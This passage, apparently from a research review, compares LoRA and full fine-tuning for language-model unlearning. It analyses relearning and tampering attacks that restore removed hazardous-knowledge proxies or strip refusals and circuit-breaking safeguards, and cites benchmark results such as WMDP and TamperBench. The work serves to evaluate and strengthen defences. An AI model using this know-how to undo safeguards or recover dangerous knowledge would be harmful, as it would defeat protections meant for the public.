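With Yao's method, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 1.3 to 2.3 points and was also ahead on the other three measures on every benchmark. LUNE's advantage therefore probably comes from its negative examples, early stopping and other training choices rather than from using an adapter. LoRA's small deficit with Yao's method may reflect tuning. Liu and colleagues say they kept the other settings identical, and if those included the learning rate, it can't have suited both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

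LUNE also reportedly cuts computation about tenfold. An adapter saves only about a third of the computation in each step, so most of the reduction must come from using fewer examples and fewer passes over them, which a developer could also do with full fine-tuning.

A more basic problem is that the benchmarks measure only the model's answers. Liu and colleagues count unlearning as successful if the model no longer produces the original answer, so a model that has learned to say "Lyon" passes even if it still stores "Paris". Rephrased questions make the test harder, but they don't show whether the original fact is still stored. LUNE's training in effect teaches the model a false fact, and teaching false facts is the one task on which Tang and colleagues found full fine-tuning clearly better than LoRA.

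The privacy test comes closer to measuring what the model retains. An attacker sees the model's outputs and guesses whether a given item was in its training data. Liu and colleagues treat lower accuracy as better and report 17 to 19 per cent for LUNE, against 24 to 28 per cent for the full fine-tuning baseline. But if half the items were in the training data, random guessing would score 50 per cent, and an attacker who scored 17 per cent could score 83 per cent by reversing every guess. The figures make more sense as the share of forgotten items that the attacker still recognised. Even then, masking could also have made the items harder to recognise from the outputs.

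Liu and colleagues report no relearning test. They describe the updates as "reversible" and list the ability to roll them back as an advantage. That is an advantage for a company that wants to correct an outdated fact, but probably not for someone who has asked for their personal data to be deleted.

### Relearning under both methods

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran relearning tests and examined what happened inside the model. Their main analysis used full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B. One forget set came from the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The accuracies below, in per cent, are the average probability that the model gives to the right option on held-out questions. Guessing would score about 25, and the original model scored 57.6.

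| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 | 57.0 |
| NPO | 23.9 | 57.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 |

NPO (negative preference optimization) adapts DPO so that the model treats the forget set as rejected answers. RMU pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a random direction, and MLP Breaking makes the outputs of the MLP layers perpendicular to their original values. All four basic methods appeared to work but lost most of their effect after retraining. The results agree with earlier work by Deeb and Roger, which Xiao and colleagues cite for recovery rates above 88 per cent.

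To explain this, Xiao and colleagues recorded the model's activations on the forget set and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which they vary most. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. For each direction v, they compared the average activations of the original model (h_o), the unlearned model (h_u) and the retrained model (h_r):

recovery = (h_u − h_r)·v / (h_u − h_o)·v.

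A value of 1 means that retraining reversed the whole change along that direction, and 0 means that it reversed none. Unlearning had mainly changed the dominant directions, where retraining often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change. A much larger share of the change survived along minor directions.

A simplified theory based on the neural tangent kernel gives the same pattern. If training changes the weights only a little, the recovery along a direction with variance σ² after T steps is about

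1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to recover to the same degree. Different texts on the same subject share the dominant directions, so retraining on some of the facts also repairs the model's handling of the others.

CIR and MCU use this difference. CIR, an earlier method, filters dominant directions out of each update. MCU, which Xiao and colleagues introduce, removes them from the activations before calculating the loss. With either method, relearning raised accuracy by only about six points.

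Xiao and colleagues then repeated the analysis with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, using ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64 for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking. In every case, the dominant directions again changed the most and recovered the most. The most easily reversed part of unlearning therefore appears to be the same with both, which is evidence that they produce similar internal changes and not just similar scores.

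The result covers one model and one subject, and Xiao and colleagues present it only in plots. Both of their measures are ratios, so the size of the change cancels out. An adapter that moved the activations a tenth as far as full fine-tuning could produce the same plot. They give no accuracy figures for the LoRA runs, so we can't tell whether adapter-based unlearning lost more or less of its effect than unlearning by full fine-tuning. It is also unclear whether they used LoRA for the retraining as well as the unlearning. They argue that MCU suits adapters equally well, but they report no accuracy for MCU with an adapter.

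### Deep Ignorance and TamperBench

Accuracy can rise after retraining for reasons other than knowledge surviving the unlearning. On the WMDP biology questions, the model unlearned by gradient ascent scored 69.0 per cent after retraining, compared with 64.0 per cent for the original model. Retraining must therefore have taught it something extra, perhaps about the style of the questions. A good control would be a model that never had the knowledge.

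In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about potentially dangerous biology. They then fine-tuned the models on that subject to see how quickly they learned it. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards, with no visible loss of general ability. This makes it more likely that unlearned models recover quickly because they still had the knowledge.

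O'Brien and colleagues used both full fine-tuning and LoRA for these attacks, with two runs of each. They plot the average of all four runs, so the results don't show whether one method recovered more than the other.

LoRA is also used to build safeguards. One safeguard that was compared with filtering is circuit breaking, which trains adapters at several layers. On harmless text, the training keeps the model's activations close to the original ones. On harmful text, it pushes them to be perpendicular to the original ones, to scramble the model's processing of that subject. Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. But fine-tuning on ordinary text unrelated to biology quickly undid it, while the filtered models stayed the same.

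The experiment doesn't show that the adapter caused this. Circuit breaking changes few directions while filtering shapes every weight, but the methods also differ in that circuit breaking changes a finished model, while filtering means the model is never taught the subject. The experiment also has no version of circuit breaking with full fine-tuning, and Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning by full fine-tuning is often fragile too. Filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, and models with circuit breaking were much less able to. No combination of the defences withstood every attack.

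Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measure full fine-tuning and LoRA separately in *TamperBench*. They tested 21 open models of up to about 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, they searched over training settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its general ability. A judging model scored harmfulness from 0 to 1. On average, the tampered models scored 0.82 after harmful full fine-tuning and 0.81 after harmful LoRA.

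This is one of the fairest comparisons of the two methods in alignment research, because each had its own search over settings. The limit on lost ability also matters because, without it, full fine-tuning cut one model's score on a general-knowledge test from 59 to 18 per cent, and a model that impaired would be of little use to an attacker even if it complied. But both averages are near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a difference between them, and averages over 21 models can hide differences in individual ones.

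Hossain and colleagues tested whether models keep refusing harmful requests, not whether removed knowledge returns. A refusing model usually still has the knowledge, so an attacker only needs to change its willingness to answer. Restoring missing facts could take a more complicated update. So although LoRA and full fine-tuning were almost equally good at removing refusals, they may not be equally good at relearning.

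In a separate preliminary experiment, they tried harmful fine-tuning on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters, but only with LoRA. These models were at least as vulnerable as the 8-billion-parameter versions, scoring 0.86 and 0.93 against 0.81 and 0.83. A successful LoRA attack is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but an unsuccessful one would have been much harder to interpret.

### Why failing and passing differ

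The purpose of a relearning test is to find out whether any practical form of training can bring the knowledge back. One success with a LoRA adapter is therefore enough to show that the knowledge was still there, provided that the test uses held-out facts and that a model without the knowledge would not have improved as much. This is true however much LoRA differs from full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can also make any weight update that an adapter can, so it could reach weights that restore the knowledge, though a particular run might not find them.

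A failure to restore the answers rules out only the training that the researchers tried. The adapter's learning rate may have been too low, or the adapter may have been on the wrong layers. Plain LoRA also showed a "lack of plasticity" when Cha and colleagues used it for unlearning. The same limitation could make it hard to restore the answers with an adapter, and the unlearning would then look more durable than it is.

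Hossain and colleagues' results depended heavily on the strength of the attack. Tuning the settings of a defence called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 under a weakened LoRA attack, but every defended model in that experiment scored at least 0.82 under a full-strength one. A weak LoRA attack can therefore make a defence look effective even when it fails against a stronger attack of the same kind.

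Methods such as MCU may be especially hard to judge with adapters because they spread the change over many minor directions. If this produces a high-rank change to the weights, a low-rank adapter can't reverse it completely, though full fine-tuning could in principle. Such a method could therefore pass an adapter-based test because of the rank limit and then fail under full fine-tuning. However, an adapter may not need to reverse the change completely to bring back the answers, and no one appears to have compared adapters with full fine-tuning on such a method.

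Researchers who can't afford full fine-tuning can still check whether their adapter-based test is strong enough to detect masking. They could run it on a second copy of the model that has unlearned the same facts by gradient ascent, which full-strength retraining is known to reverse. If the adapter can't restore the facts in that copy, its failure to restore them after the new method is almost no evidence that the knowledge is gone.
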